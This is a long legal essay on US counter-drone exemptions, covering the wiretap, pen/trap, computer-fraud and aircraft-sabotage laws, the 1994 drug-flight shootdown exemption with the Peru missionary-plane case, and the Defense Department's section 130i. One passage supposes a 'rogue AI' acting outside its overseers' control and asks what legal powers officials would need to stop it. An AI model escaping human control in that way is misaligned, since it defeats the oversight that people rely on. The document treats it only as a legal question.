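# Counter-drone exemptions in US law and what they imply for action against rogue AI

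## Why disabling a drone could be a federal crime

A US police officer who sees an unknown drone hovering over a full football stadium has several technical means of stopping it, but using almost any of them may be a federal crime. Congress wrote the relevant laws to protect telephone calls, computers, satellites and passenger aircraft, mostly long before small drones went on general sale. A drone is an aircraft that carries a computer and depends on a radio link, so each of these laws may also protect drones. Congress has responded with exemptions, which are statutes that let named officials take listed actions against drones "notwithstanding" named criminal laws. The Departments of Defense and Energy received theirs in 2016, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice in 2018. In December 2025 Congress extended the 2018 exemption to state and local police who complete federal training,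 but officers without that training are still not exempt.

In *Statement of Christopher Hardee and Micheal Torphy*, testimony to the Senate from the Justice Department and the FBI, Hardee and Torphy (2025) described a drone flight over M&T Bank Stadium in Baltimore during a National Football League championship game in January 2024. The Justice Department brought felony charges the next month. Police need no exemption to look for the pilot, order the pilot to land the drone or make an arrest. The legal difficulty begins when they act on the drone itself or its signals.

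### The radio link and how to break it

The statutory definition of a drone, which appears in *Suspicious UAS Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025), includes the aircraft, its controller and the communication links between them. The controller uses those links to send commands such as turn, climb or land. The aircraft sends back telemetry (data on its position, speed and battery) and often live video. It also receives signals from Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites, which it uses to calculate its position.

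Detection means finding, identifying or tracking a drone. Radar, cameras, infrared sensors and microphones pick up the drone's body, heat or noise. Radio receivers pick up the signals between the drone and its controller. They can also show the direction of the controller, which helps police find the pilot, whom they would usually rather reach than the drone. According to Hardee and Torphy, the FBI detected 1,210 drones flying illegally at events where it worked under its own exemption, and located the operator in 377 cases.

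A receiver can identify a drone in two ways. It can decode the signal and read its contents, such as the drone's serial number, or it can measure only the signal's outward features, such as frequency, strength, bandwidth and timing, and compare them with a library of known drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401 Issues Counter-Drone Sensor Guide Emphasizing Privacy Protections* describes the second method as "signal fingerprinting", which does not require decoding the message. Much of the law depends on which method the receiver uses.

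The statutes call stopping a drone "mitigation." A joint advisory issued in August 2020 by the federal aviation and communications regulators and the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security (FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS, 2020) divided the methods into non-kinetic and kinetic. Non-kinetic methods include jamming, spoofing and hacking. A jammer transmits on the drone's frequency more strongly than the controller does, so that commands no longer get through, or it drowns out the GPS signal. Spoofing replaces a true signal with a false one, such as a false position that makes the drone drift off course. Hacking targets the link or the onboard processor and may let the officer fly the drone. Kinetic methods physically stop the drone with nets, projectiles or lasers.

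All of these methods can go wrong, and the kinetic ones can kill people. Jennifer Daskal was deputy homeland security adviser during the wave of reported drone sightings over New Jersey in late 2024, and she describes that experience in *Written Testimony of Jennifer Daskal* (2025). Several of the reported drones were crewed aircraft, and anyone who had fired a projectile at them would probably have killed the people aboard. Even when the target is a drone, disabling it over a stadium could make it fall on the crowd.

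### Laws on signals, computers and satellites

The pen/trap statute (chapter 206 of title 18 of the U.S. Code) applies earliest, at the detection stage. It is named after pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, which recorded the numbers a telephone dialled and the numbers that called it. The statute now bars anyone from using a device or process to record, decode or capture "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling" information without a court order or an exception. For a drone, that information could include a serial number or a network address. The offence carries up to a year in prison.

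Its exceptions do little to help the officer at the stadium. Police can get a pen/trap order only to further an ongoing criminal investigation, as the FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS noted, and there may be no such investigation when a drone appears. Private security staff cannot get an order. The remaining exceptions apply only to providers of communication services.

The Wiretap Act (chapter 119 of the same title) protects the content of a communication, which it defines as information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". The four agencies took the view that data passing between machines can be content, which would include a command telling a drone to climb or a frame of its video. Intentional interception carries up to five years in prison, and the victim may also sue. Section 2512 makes it a crime to make, sell or possess equipment designed mainly for secret interception, but exempts government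 officers acting in the normal course of their work.

The Wiretap Act has more exceptions than the pen/trap statute. Police may intercept communications with a court order, or without one in certain emergencies if they apply for an order within 48 hours. A party to the communication may also consent to the interception, but here that party is the pilot. Two other exceptions seem to cover drones, one for electronic communications "readily accessible to the general public" and one for radio communications transmitted by an aeronautical communications system, but a 2013 ruling against Google has made both doubtful.

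Mitigation could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA (18 U.S.C. 1030), which bars people from obtaining information by accessing a "protected computer" without authorization, and from intentionally damaging such a computer, including by sending it code or a command. A protected computer is, broadly, any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce. The FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS thought the term broad enough to cover a drone's control system. An officer who breaks into the control link and flies the drone away has arguably accessed a protected computer without authorization, and one who sends a command that crashes the drone has arguably damaged one. The maximum sentence for most first offences is between one and ten years, depending on the act and the harm. However, the CFAA exempts lawfully authorized activity by federal and state law enforcement agencies.

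The satellite-interference law (18 U.S.C. 1367) makes it a crime to obstruct or hinder a satellite transmission, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Jamming a drone's GPS reception or feeding it a false GPS signal could do that. The law's exception is narrower than the CFAA's. It covers law enforcement and intelligence agencies "of the United States" but doesn't mention the states, so a city police officer probably falls outside it. Jamming can also violate separate statutes on radio interference.

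### Laws on aircraft

The Aircraft Sabotage Act (18 U.S.C. 32) carries heavier penalties. Anyone who willfully damages, destroys, disables or wrecks an aircraft faces up to 20 years in prison, and a separate section allows a life sentence or the death penalty if someone dies as a result. Congress passed the Act in 1956 with airliners in mind, which have people aboard, unlike drones. When Congress rewrote it in 1984 to carry out a treaty on civil aviation, it gave its reason in notes that are still in the U.S. Code: such offences "place innocent lives in jeopardy".

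The statute still applies to most drones through a series of definitions, which Fox Rothschild's *Drones and Guns Don't Mix* (2021), a law firm's commentary, sets out. Section 32 protects aircraft in the "special aircraft jurisdiction of the United States". That jurisdiction includes any "civil aircraft of the United States", which means an aircraft registered under chapter 441 of title 49. The FAA requires owners to register most drones under that chapter, so a registered drone is a protected aircraft. Fox Rothschild concluded that only unregistered drones are unprotected. But section 32 may cover those too, since its text, as reproduced by TRAC, a service that tracks federal prosecutions, also protects any civil aircraft used in interstate air commerce and does not mention registration there. Congress removed most of the remaining doubt in 2018, when it defined an unmanned aircraft as "an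 aircraft" that nobody can directly control from on board.

Using a shotgun, net or laser to bring down a drone clearly fits the wording of Section 32. So does jamming if it disables the drone, which is generally its purpose. The statute has no exception for police. Whether it applies to federal officers at all became a practical question in 1994, in connection with drug flights.

The aircraft piracy statute (49 U.S.C. 46502) carries the heaviest penalty of the six laws, a minimum of 20 years in prison for seizing or taking control of an aircraft. An officer who takes over a drone by radio does take control of it, but the statute fits this conduct worst of the six. The offence also requires "wrongful intent", and its definition refers to force, violence, threats or intimidation, which suits a hijacker with hostages. The FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS suggested that an intent to take control without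 legal authority could count as wrongful intent. That reading is nearly circular, since it makes the taking wrongful because nobody authorized it. An officer who lands a suspicious drone in an empty car park to protect a crowd would have a good argument against the charge.

The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026) matches acts to laws much as the four agencies did. The table below follows the agencies' reading. The agencies said only that a law "may apply" to an act. A dash marks a law with no obvious bearing on the act.

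| Act | Pen/trap statute | Wiretap Act | CFAA | Satellite-interference law | Aircraft Sabotage Act | Aircraft piracy statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching by radar, camera, infrared or microphone | less likely | less likely | — | — | — | — |
| Reading serial numbers or addresses from the link | may apply | only if content comes with them | — | — | — | — |
| Reading commands, telemetry or video | may apply | may apply | — | — | — | — |
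| Jamming the control link | — | — | may apply | only if the link runs by satellite | may apply | may apply |
| Jamming or faking GPS | — | — | may apply | may apply | may apply | may apply |
| Taking over the drone by radio | may apply | may apply | may apply | — | may apply | may apply |
| Catching it in a net | — | — | — | — | may apply | may apply |
| Hitting it with a projectile or laser | — | — | — | — | may apply | — |

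### The advisory of August 2020

The four agencies wrote their advisory for people outside the federal government, such as local police, prison authorities, airports and stadium owners. Companies were selling them counter-drone equipment. In the Department of Justice's press release, *Interagency Issues Advisory on Use of Technology*, Jeffrey Rosen, then deputy attorney general, said the sellers might not fully discuss the legal requirements. The release also described the authority to use such equipment as "far from clear".

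The agencies reflected that uncertainty in the advisory by writing that detection and mitigation "may implicate" the criminal laws, and almost never that a given device breaks one. They also rejected the assumptions that passive equipment is legal and active equipment illegal, or that detection is safe and only mitigation risky. Legality depends on how the particular device works and how its owner uses it. For example, a stadium might have two passive receivers on its roof, both sold as drone detectors. One measures the strength and direction of a signal, while the other decodes the signal to show the drone's serial number. The second falls squarely within the words of the pen/trap statute. The first arguably falls outside them, though the word "captures" leaves some doubt.

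For each law, the agencies listed questions a buyer should ask a lawyer, such as whether the device collects content and whether an exception applies. They told buyers not to rely on the vendor's word, and they do not review products for legality themselves. According to a footnote, the advisory does not cover what public safety agencies may do under their general powers in "exigent circumstances", meaning an emergency that leaves no time for the usual procedure. That exclusion is relevant to the officer at the stadium. The advisory also does not cover state law or civil lawsuits, and it is guidance with no binding force.

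Equipment makers and users have since designed their systems around the distinction between a signal's outward features and its content. The *Guide for the Science of Counter UAS Operations*, from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, describes receivers that typically process the raw signal in real time and then discard it without storing its content. President Trump's June 2025 executive order, *Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty* (Federal Register), directed the heads of the four agencies, with the Secretary of Transportation acting for the FAA, to revise the advisory within 30 days.

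Daskal, a former acting general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security, told the Senate in May 2025 that federal and state laws make mitigation and most detection unlawful unless a statute expressly permits them. Two months later, Hardee and Torphy, speaking for the Justice Department, warned more cautiously of "significant legal uncertainty" about the most effective equipment if Congress let the department's own exemption lapse. Their wording fits the material better, because no court ruling on a police counter-drone device supports Daskal's "unlawful", and she said only "likely" about the pen/trap statute. Still, a serious chance of committing a felony may deter someone from switching on a jammer as much as certainty would.

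### *Joffe v. Google* and the Wiretap Act's exceptions

The only court case in the advisory's discussion of these laws concerns Google's Street View service, not drones. While Google's cars photographed streets for the service, they also collected data from unencrypted Wi-Fi networks in the houses they passed, including the payload, which is everything a connected device transmits. People whose data Google had taken sued under the Wiretap Act. Google replied that the signals were "readily accessible to the general public".

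Google made two arguments for that defence. Under a special definition in the Wiretap Act, a "radio communication" counts as readily accessible if it is not scrambled or encrypted and meets a few other conditions. Google argued that this definition applied because Wi-Fi travels by radio and these networks were unencrypted. Alternatively, it argued that the signals were readily accessible in the everyday sense, since anyone nearby with the right equipment could pick them up.

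The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both branches in September 2013 in *Joffe v. Google, Inc* (2013). Willamette Law Online's *Joffe v. Google, Inc* (2013) explains that the judges gave "radio communication" its ordinary meaning, which they took to be a broadcast made up mainly of sound, and Wi-Fi data is neither a broadcast nor mainly sound. On the fallback, which concerns whether the public can readily receive the signals, the court found that they do not travel far and that most people lack the skill to intercept and decode them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, disputed the fallback finding in a brief for a rehearing. ITIF (2013) argued that television sets are sophisticated decoders too, yet nobody doubts that the public can readily receive an unscrambled television broadcast. The court then issued an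 amended opinion. According to EPIC, a privacy organization, it kept only the holding that Wi-Fi data is not a "radio communication" and left the fallback undecided.

A drone's commands, telemetry and video are not a broadcast of sound, so on the court's reasoning its link is probably not a "radio communication" either. The special definition of "readily accessible" would then not apply, even if the pilot never encrypted the link. The exception for aeronautical systems also covers only radio communications, so it probably would not apply either, even if the link were shown to be an aeronautical system. That leaves the ordinary meaning of "readily accessible", on which the court first ruled against Google and then withdrew its ruling.

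None of this shows that reading a drone's signals is a crime. The decision binds courts only in the western states and concerned Wi-Fi in people's homes, and another court could well distinguish a family's e-mail from a machine's battery level. The Supreme Court declined to take the case. An officer in Baltimore could argue for the older, broader understanding of radio more easily than an officer in Los Angeles could. The Wiretap Act's exceptions would not settle the pen/trap question in either city, because the pen/trap statute has no exception for signals that the public can readily receive.

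### Objections, defences and actual prosecutions

Some lawyers thought the government had overstated the problem. After the 2025 extension, Fox Rothschild called the Justice Department's analysis "cursory and flawed". The firm said the department had suggested that police might be violating the Wiretap Act, the pen/trap statute and the CFAA, never resolved the question, and then refused for years to clarify it. "Cursory" is fair, since the 2020 advisory consists largely of questions, but "flawed" is harder to assess because the firm did not say what the flaw was. It may be the department's reading of the aircraft piracy statute, but not its reading of the Aircraft Sabotage Act, which Fox Rothschild's own chain of definitions supports.

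Lee (2025), in *Federal Limits On Counter-Drone Options Need Updating*, accepted the government's reading and looked for a defence. Lee, a lawyer in private practice and the senior legal officer of the Virginia National Guard, argued that people keep their right to defend themselves and others when the attacker uses a drone, and that police may use objectively reasonable force. Someone who shoots down a drone as it dives at a crowd might therefore defeat a charge under the Aircraft Sabotage Act. But they could raise this defence only after being charged, and Lee thought it plausible only for those who follow careful procedures for identifying the threat and choosing a proportionate response. The defence is much weaker for an officer who jams a drone that is only hovering and filming, and it gives a police department little basis for buying jammers. Lee also proposed that Congress amend the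 two aircraft statutes so that they no longer cover unmanned aircraft, which would remove the heaviest penalties but leave the laws on signals, computers and satellites unchanged.

Few people have been prosecuted for disabling a drone, and the cases involve guns. In 2019 the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association reported that the federal government had yet to prosecute anyone for shooting one down. Technology Liberation Front's *Encounters of the Drone Kind* (2020) lists shootings in which some shooters received only a warning and others faced felony charges under state law. The first federal indictment came in 2021, after Wendell Goney of Mount Dora, Florida, shot down a sheriff's drone with a .22 rifle. Fox Rothschild put his maximum sentence at 30 years, which presumably includes the charge over the rifle, since Goney had 29 earlier felony convictions and could not lawfully own one. He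 pleaded guilty in 2023, and the judge gave him four years. Reason's *Florida Man Sentenced to 4 Years in Federal Prison* pointed out that the sentence was for possessing the gun, not for destroying the drone.

WFTV's *Ocala man receives 15-month prison sentence for shooting at police drone* reported in September 2026 that a federal court had sentenced another Florida man, Justin Kress, to 15 months in prison for shooting at a police drone and ordered him to pay $8,200 in restitution. A man in Lehigh Acres who allegedly fired a BB rifle at a sheriff's drone that June was charged under state law, according to Digital Camera World's *As a photographer, even I find drones annoying*. TRAC counted six federal prosecutions under section 32 in the fiscal year to March 2026, a figure that covers all aircraft.

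None of these accounts records a charge against a police officer, a public agency or a company for stopping a drone. Prosecutors have wide discretion, and it is hard to imagine one eager to try an officer who had protected a stadium, so the risk of prosecution may have been small. Officials obeyed the laws anyway. Daskal told the Senate that some airport operators refrained from installing any detection equipment because they were confused about what the law allowed. According to Hardee and Torphy, state prisons could not use the counter-drone equipment available to federal prisons and had to pursue smugglers by finding the pilots. An agency that never uses a jammer never produces a test case, which is one reason the legal question stayed open.

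### How an exemption works

A counter-drone exemption opens with a clause that permits certain acts "notwithstanding" a list of other statutes, so the permission prevails wherever one of those statutes would forbid the act. Congress used this method instead of rewriting each of the six laws to exclude drones or adding a police exception to each. The current clause for state and local police, which the FCC (2026) quoted in a public notice, lists exactly the six laws in the table: section 46502 of title 49 and, from title 18, sections 32, 1030 and 1367 and chapters 119 and 206. The clause also overrides state and local law.

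The listed laws still apply to everyone else, and to the exempt officer when she acts outside the permission. Suppose an exemption lets trained police jam drones that threaten a stadium. An officer who does so commits no offence under the six laws, but all six apply if she takes the jammer home and uses it on a neighbour's drone. The clause also gives no protection from laws it does not list, such as section 1362 of title 18, which protects communications that the military or civil defence services use. An officer whose jammer also cut off an emergency crew's radios could not rely on the clause if charged under that section. No statute can lift the Constitution's limits on searches either.

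Congress can exempt an act to remove doubt about whether it is legal, so an exemption doesn't prove that the act was a crime before. Hardee and Torphy attributed the 2018 exemption to legal uncertainty, and the Congressional Research Service refers to relief from "possible violations". But exemptions weaken the legal position of those who lack one. After the first exemption, a police chief who claimed that the old laws had never covered drones had to explain why Congress had passed it. The FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS also stressed that Congress had authorized only four departments, and warned everyone else that the criminal laws might still apply to them.

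A rogue AI is one that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and outside their control. To stop one, officials might have to read its communications, or enter or disable the computers it runs on. The Wiretap Act, the pen/trap statute and the CFAA may protect those computers much as they protect a drone. Would the government need exemptions like those for counter-drone work before it acted, and what would they leave uncovered?

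## The 1994 exemption for shooting down drug flights

Whether officials need an exemption to act against a drone or a rogue AI depends first on whether general criminal laws also bind government officers. If they do not, a federal agency needs an exemption only as a precaution. The Justice Department had to answer that question for the Aircraft Sabotage Act in 1994, because the United States was helping Peru and Colombia intercept drug flights.

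At the time, Peru grew more than half of the world's coca, and smugglers flew half-processed cocaine from there to Colombia in small planes. American radar stations and aircraft tracked the planes and gave their positions to the two countries' air forces. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on a Review of United States Assistance* (2001), in 1993 Peru was putting into effect a law that contemplated deadly force against such planes, and Colombia announced a similar policy in the spring of 1994. On 1 May 1994 the US Defense Department stopped sharing the planes' positions because government lawyers feared that Americans who supplied them might be committing a crime.

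### The July 1994 opinion

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the rest of the executive branch on what the law allows. On 14 July 1994, in *United States Assistance to Countries that Shoot Down Civil Aircraft* (1994), it found a "substantial risk" that Americans who helped with the shootdowns were aiding and abetting violations of the Aircraft Sabotage Act.

The lawyers began with section 32(b)(2), which Congress added in 1984 to carry out the Montreal Convention, a treaty against attacks on civil aviation. The section makes it a crime to willfully destroy a civil aircraft registered abroad, or damage one so that it cannot fly safely, even in another country. A smuggler's plane counts as a civil aircraft because the definition excludes only planes that governments own or lease for their own use. The lawyers rejected a suggestion that the air forces could lawfully fire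 on planes with no registration or with painted-over numbers, partly because the treaty protects civil aircraft even if they are unregistered.

The lawyers then had to show that the section covered people acting for a government. It has no exception for police or soldiers. The lawyers also pointed to the older part of section 32, in force since 1956, which has similar wording. The department had already used that part to pursue the people it held responsible for bombing Pan Am Flight 103 on Libya's behalf, and if it covered Libyan agents, the newer part should too. The history of the 1984 law supported the same reading. President Reagan had sent the bill to Congress in a package aimed largely at terrorism by foreign states, the year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had flown over Soviet territory. The Soviet Union could have called that attack enforcement of its airspace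 laws, so an unwritten exception for law enforcement might have excused it.

Nothing in the section's wording or history distinguished American officers from foreign ones. In a footnote, the lawyers said the section would apply directly to Americans who shot down a foreign civil plane.

The Americans in Peru and Colombia were only helping, so the lawyers turned to the general law on aiding and abetting (18 U.S.C. 2), which makes a helper guilty if he knows of the crime, wants it to succeed and does something to assist it. The Americans knew about the shootdowns, since Colombia had announced its policy and Peru had already fired on planes. Supplying a target's position was plainly assistance. It was harder to show that they wanted the crime to succeed, because the United States could declare that it opposed shootdowns. The lawyers thought a court could infer this if the helper knew his help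 was essential to a grave crime. They compared it to selling petrol to someone the seller knows is making firebombs for terrorists. They concluded that, without reliable assurances from the two governments, agencies could not give help that had a "reasonably foreseeable possibility" of being used in a shootdown.

The office later narrowed this last part. In the U.S. Justice Department's *Liability of Contractors in Airbridge Denial Programs* (2004), the office wrote that a helper must act with the purpose of making the crime succeed, and that its 1994 test appeared to go further than the statute. It did not change its view that the Aircraft Sabotage Act covers government personnel.

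### Armed conflict and self-defence

The lawyers did not think section 32(b)(2) applied to American forces acting in a state of hostilities, whether or not Congress had declared war. The Montreal Convention dealt with saboteurs and terrorists, while the law of armed conflict already governed when a military could attack a civil plane. Applying the section during hostilities could also make criminals of soldiers who reasonably defended themselves. For example, the lawyers did not think it should apply to the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, apparently because its commander believed the airliner was about to attack.

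Outside armed conflict, an officer could use deadly force against a civil aircraft if she reasonably believed that it threatened serious physical harm to her or someone else. The threat had to be direct and immediate, with no reasonably safe alternative. A smuggler who fired on a police plane or tried to ram it would meet that test, but one who only ignored orders to land would not, even though the two air forces intended to target such smugglers. Police could arrest him and seize the plane after he landed, but they could not bomb it on the runway.

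### What Congress exempted

On 1 July 1994, the Senate passed an amendment to allow the help. The written opinion is dated two weeks later, but it summarized advice the office had already given. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the Defense Department, the State Department and the CIA wanted to resume sharing intelligence. The Justice Department was neutral, and the Transportation Department objected that the amendment would endanger civilian aircraft. Some State Department officials also warned, in a statement quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, that a shootdown that killed innocent people "would likely be a serious diplomatic embarrassment".

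The exemption became law on 5 October 1994 and is now section 2291-4 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. It allows authorized employees and agents of a foreign country, including its armed forces, to damage, disable or destroy an aircraft in that country's territory or airspace. Authorized US employees and agents may assist them with intelligence, training, logistics and other support, and nobody may sue them or the United States over that assistance. The exemption does not allow Americans to shoot down aircraft themselves. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it is broader than the counter-drone exemption for state and local police, which covers only six listed laws.

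The exemption applies only if there is a reasonable suspicion that the aircraft is primarily engaged in drug trafficking. The president must also have determined that interdiction is necessary because trafficking poses an extraordinary threat to the foreign country's national security, and that the country has "appropriate procedures" to protect innocent people in the air and on the ground. At a minimum, those procedures must include effective means to identify and warn an aircraft before anyone uses force. President Clinton made this determination for Colombia on 1 December 1994 and for Peru a week later. American help to Peru resumed in March 1995.

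A memorandum attached to the Peruvian determination set out the procedures. A Peruvian fighter pilot had to try to reach the suspect plane by radio. If that failed, he had to use internationally recognized visual signals, such as flying in front of the plane and rocking his wings. If the suspect pilot ignored those too, the fighter pilot could fire warning shots with permission from a Peruvian general or the general's chief of staff. He needed permission again before firing to disable the plane. Americans in the programme had to watch for breaches and report them.

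### The missionary plane

On 20 April 2001 a Peruvian fighter fired on a floatplane carrying five Americans after the fighter's crew mistook the plane's behaviour for a smuggler's, according to the U.S. State Department's *Peru Investigation Report* (2001). The plane belonged to a Baptist mission, and Kevin Donaldson was flying Jim and Veronica Bowers and their two children home to Iquitos, a Peruvian city on the Amazon.

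A radar aircraft that the CIA operated had found the floatplane near the Brazilian border about an hour earlier. A Peruvian liaison officer aboard the CIA aircraft directed the fighter and sought the permissions. The Senate Intelligence Committee reconstructed what followed from recordings and interviews:

- At 10:36 the liaison officer began calling the floatplane by radio. Donaldson's radio was on another band, because he had been trying to reach his wife.
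- At 10:38 the fighter pilot read out the floatplane's tail number. The liaison officer had a list that identified its owner as the mission, but did not check it.
- At 10:41, five minutes after the first call, the general in command gave permission to shoot. The fighter pilot had made no visual signals.
- Just before 10:46 the fighter pilot fired and missed.
- Less than a minute later the American crew heard Donaldson talking to the Iquitos control tower. They tried to make the liaison officer understand, but the fighter fired again 97 seconds after Donaldson's call began.

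The shots killed Veronica Bowers and her seven-month-old daughter, Charity, and wounded Donaldson in the leg, but he landed the burning plane on the river.

The American pilot of the radar aircraft had doubted from early on that the floatplane was a smuggler's. At about 10:40 he told his base, "I do not recommend phase three at this time," referring to the shooting. But only the Peruvians could order a shootdown, so the Americans, who had the strongest doubts, had no authority to stop it. This arrangement fits an exemption that allows Americans to assist but not to shoot.

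The committee found that both countries had let the safeguards erode since 1994. Crews had stopped practising visual signals, and they tended to assume that an intercepted plane without a flight plan was a smuggler's. The CIA Inspector General's *Procedures Used in Narcotics Airbridge Denial Program in Peru, 1995-2001* (2008) found breaches of the required procedures from the start, in all 15 shootdowns in which the CIA took part, the first of them in May 1995. None included the visual signals, although 11 took place in daylight. Pilots fired no warning shots in nine, and in ten the target did not have a reasonable time to respond. Yet CIA officers reported full compliance in all but one case, and the agency passed many of these false assurances to Congress. Some officers told investigators that an honest report might have led to a review that ended the programme.

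The CIA later said that its own accountability board had found no evidence of a cover-up, and that there had been reasonable suspicion in every shootdown except the missionaries'. The claim about suspicion conflicts with the CIA Inspector General's finding that in nine of the 15 shootdowns, including the missionaries', the crews had failed to establish reasonable suspicion by identifying the plane's tail number or finding out whether it had a flight plan. The denial of a cover-up is also hard to accept, because the inspector general found that the agency had withheld the results of an internal review from Congress, the National Security Council and the Justice Department, and that its lawyers had advised managers to avoid putting findings in writing.

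The United States paid the victims $8 million. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation but in February 2005 declined to prosecute any CIA officers, after the agency promised to discipline them itself. The CIA eventually sanctioned 16 people for failures of reporting and supervision.

It is unclear whether anyone lost immunity because of the breaches. The inspector general wrote that immunity depended on following the procedures. The exemption's wording is more lenient. It requires the president to determine that a country has procedures in place, not that its pilots follow them each time. But it does require reasonable suspicion of the particular aircraft, which by the CIA's own account was missing on 20 April. The exemption therefore probably did not cover the last shootdown, and on the inspector general's findings it may not have covered eight earlier ones. Even so, under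 the purpose test that the Office of Legal Counsel adopted in 2004, an American who had urged the Peruvians to wait would hardly be guilty of aiding the April shootdown.

The United States suspended its help to both countries after the shootdown. In December 2001 Congress added a yearly report requirement and limited the exemption to countries the president has certified within the previous 12 months. Notes in the U.S. Code show that presidents certified Colombia every year from 2003 to 2024, and Brazil from 2004 to 2014. They list no certification for Peru after 1994.

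### Whether officers need an exemption at all

The Office of Legal Counsel had to address the contrary view that general criminal laws often do not apply to officers carrying out authorized public duties. It cited two Supreme Court cases that support this view. In *United States v. Kirby* (1869), the court held that a law against obstructing the mail did not apply to officers who delayed it by arresting a mail carrier for murder. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the court said that a law covering all persons may exclude public officers if including them would be absurd, such as applying a speed limit to the driver of a fire engine. But the court in *Nardone* still held that federal agents were bound by a ban on intercepting telephone calls.

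The office had accepted the argument in 1984 for the Neutrality Act, which forbids launching military expeditions from the United States against countries with which it is at peace. The office took that law's purpose to be protecting the president's control of foreign policy, so it would have made little sense to use it against officials carrying out that policy. By contrast, the Aircraft Sabotage Act was meant to protect civil aviation from armed attack, and an exception for American officials would have worked against that. The office therefore warned that other criminal laws would each need their own analysis.

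Neither opinion concerns drones, but their reasoning suggests roughly how the law would treat a federal counter-drone team without an exemption. If a drone dived at a crowd, the team could shoot it down in defence of others. In 2004 the office said that this defence is presumed to be available against criminal prohibitions generally, so it might also apply to charges under laws other than the Aircraft Sabotage Act.

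A drone that only hovers and films poses no such immediate threat. The team's best argument would be that nobody is aboard, so disabling it does not endanger life in the way Congress feared in 1984. That argument is better than the one the Peruvian pilots had, but it is weaker if the drone could fall on spectators. The team would still have to explain why section 32 contains an unwritten exception for federal drone teams when the Justice Department found none for drug enforcement. The 1994 exemption makes that harder, because Congress gave officers a conditional permission that they would not have needed if the Act had never applied to them.

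The argument is weaker still for the Wiretap Act and the pen/trap statute. Both specify when police need a court order, which would make little sense if the statutes did not bind police. The other three laws matter less, since the CFAA and the satellite-interference law exempt federal law enforcement and the aircraft piracy statute fits such conduct poorly. A federal team would therefore face fairly little legal risk in a real emergency. The risk would be greater if the team decoded a drone's signals to find the pilot, or jammed the drone before it threatened anyone.

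## The exemptions for the Defense and Energy Departments

Until December 2016, even the US military had no clear legal permission to stop a drone over its own bases. Earlier that year, the FAA had announced that it considered drones covered by the federal ban on shooting down aircraft. The Pentagon issued its own interim guidance on countering drones that August, but guidance cannot change a criminal law. C4ISRNET's *NDAA and the Counter-Drone Challenge*, a commentary on the December law, remarked that one would have expected an obvious exception for the military, but Congress evidently had to write one.

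Two exemptions became law on 23 December 2016 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. One was for the Defense Department and the other for the Energy Department, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and factories.

### Why Congress began with military and nuclear sites

The following year, the Department of Defense (2017) explained in a legislative proposal that the risk of liability under the older criminal laws discouraged agencies from testing counter-drone equipment as well as using it. But this was equally true of other departments. The proposal listed border patrols, prisons and firefighting among the operations that drones could endanger.

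The bill's history explains the order better. The first version came from a House subcommittee that handles nuclear weapons, missile defence, military satellites and the Energy Department's weapons programmes. Its part of the bill, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 4909—FY17 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2016), included a section on protecting nuclear facilities from drones. The subcommittee therefore started with the sites where an attack could do the most damage, and it could put the section in a bill that Congress passes every year.

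An early draft by Rogers, a congressman from Alabama, was much narrower than the final law. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print for H.R. 4909* (Rogers, 2016) would have let the Secretary of Energy disrupt, take over, confiscate or destroy a drone that posed an "imminent threat" to a site storing or using special nuclear material, such as plutonium. It did not mention detection or set aside any criminal law, so an officer acting under it would have had to argue that permission to disrupt a drone implied permission to break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The final law expressly set aside the criminal laws, allowed detection and dropped the word "imminent".

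In 2017 the Defense Department asked Congress for a much broader exemption, which would have let the head of any executive department use counter-drone equipment to protect places and operations that that department designated under a common government policy. The exemption would have expired at the end of 2022. Congress instead rewrote the Defense Department's own exemption in December 2017 and gave the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice a separate one in 2018.

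### What section 130i permits

The Defense Department's exemption is section 130i of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. Its current text authorizes the Secretary of Defense to act and to authorize action by members of the armed forces, civilian employees and contractors whose duties include safety, security or protection. A contractor must first complete training on the particular counter-drone system, and the Secretary must certify that training.

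These people may take six actions:

- Detect, identify, monitor and track a drone, including by intercepting communications "used to control" it.
- Warn its operator, by radio or other means.
- Disrupt control of the drone, including by jamming its radio link.
- Seize or exercise control of it.
- Confiscate it.
- Use reasonable force to disable, damage or destroy it.

The first action permits interception only of communications used to control the drone. A command to climb plainly qualifies. Live video might too if the pilot steers by it, but video that the drone uploads after the flight probably doesn't.

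Any action must be necessary to mitigate a threat to the safety or security of a covered facility or asset, meaning a place, person or mission that the exemption protects. Congress left the definition of "threat" to the Secretary of Defense, in consultation with the Secretary of Transportation. That gives the Pentagon considerable discretion. For example, a narrow definition may stop a commander from acting even where the statute would allow it.

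The Pentagon's guidance must require its personnel to consider the risk of injury, damage to property and the effect on privacy. Where practicable, they must also consider identifying or warning the operator before they jam, seize or shoot down the drone. They need not do so if a warning would endanger people, help a suspect escape or jeopardize an investigation. This duty is weaker than the one in the 1994 exemption for drug flights, which depended on procedures for warning an aircraft before anyone fired. The difference is reasonable when nobody is aboard, but it would matter if personnel mistook a crewed plane for a drone.

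A draft amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) included a sentence saying that the warning rule did not limit a service member's right of self-defence. The enacted text omits that sentence. The omission probably changes little, because the Justice Department had already concluded that self-defence is presumed to be available against federal criminal charges.

### The Transportation Department's part

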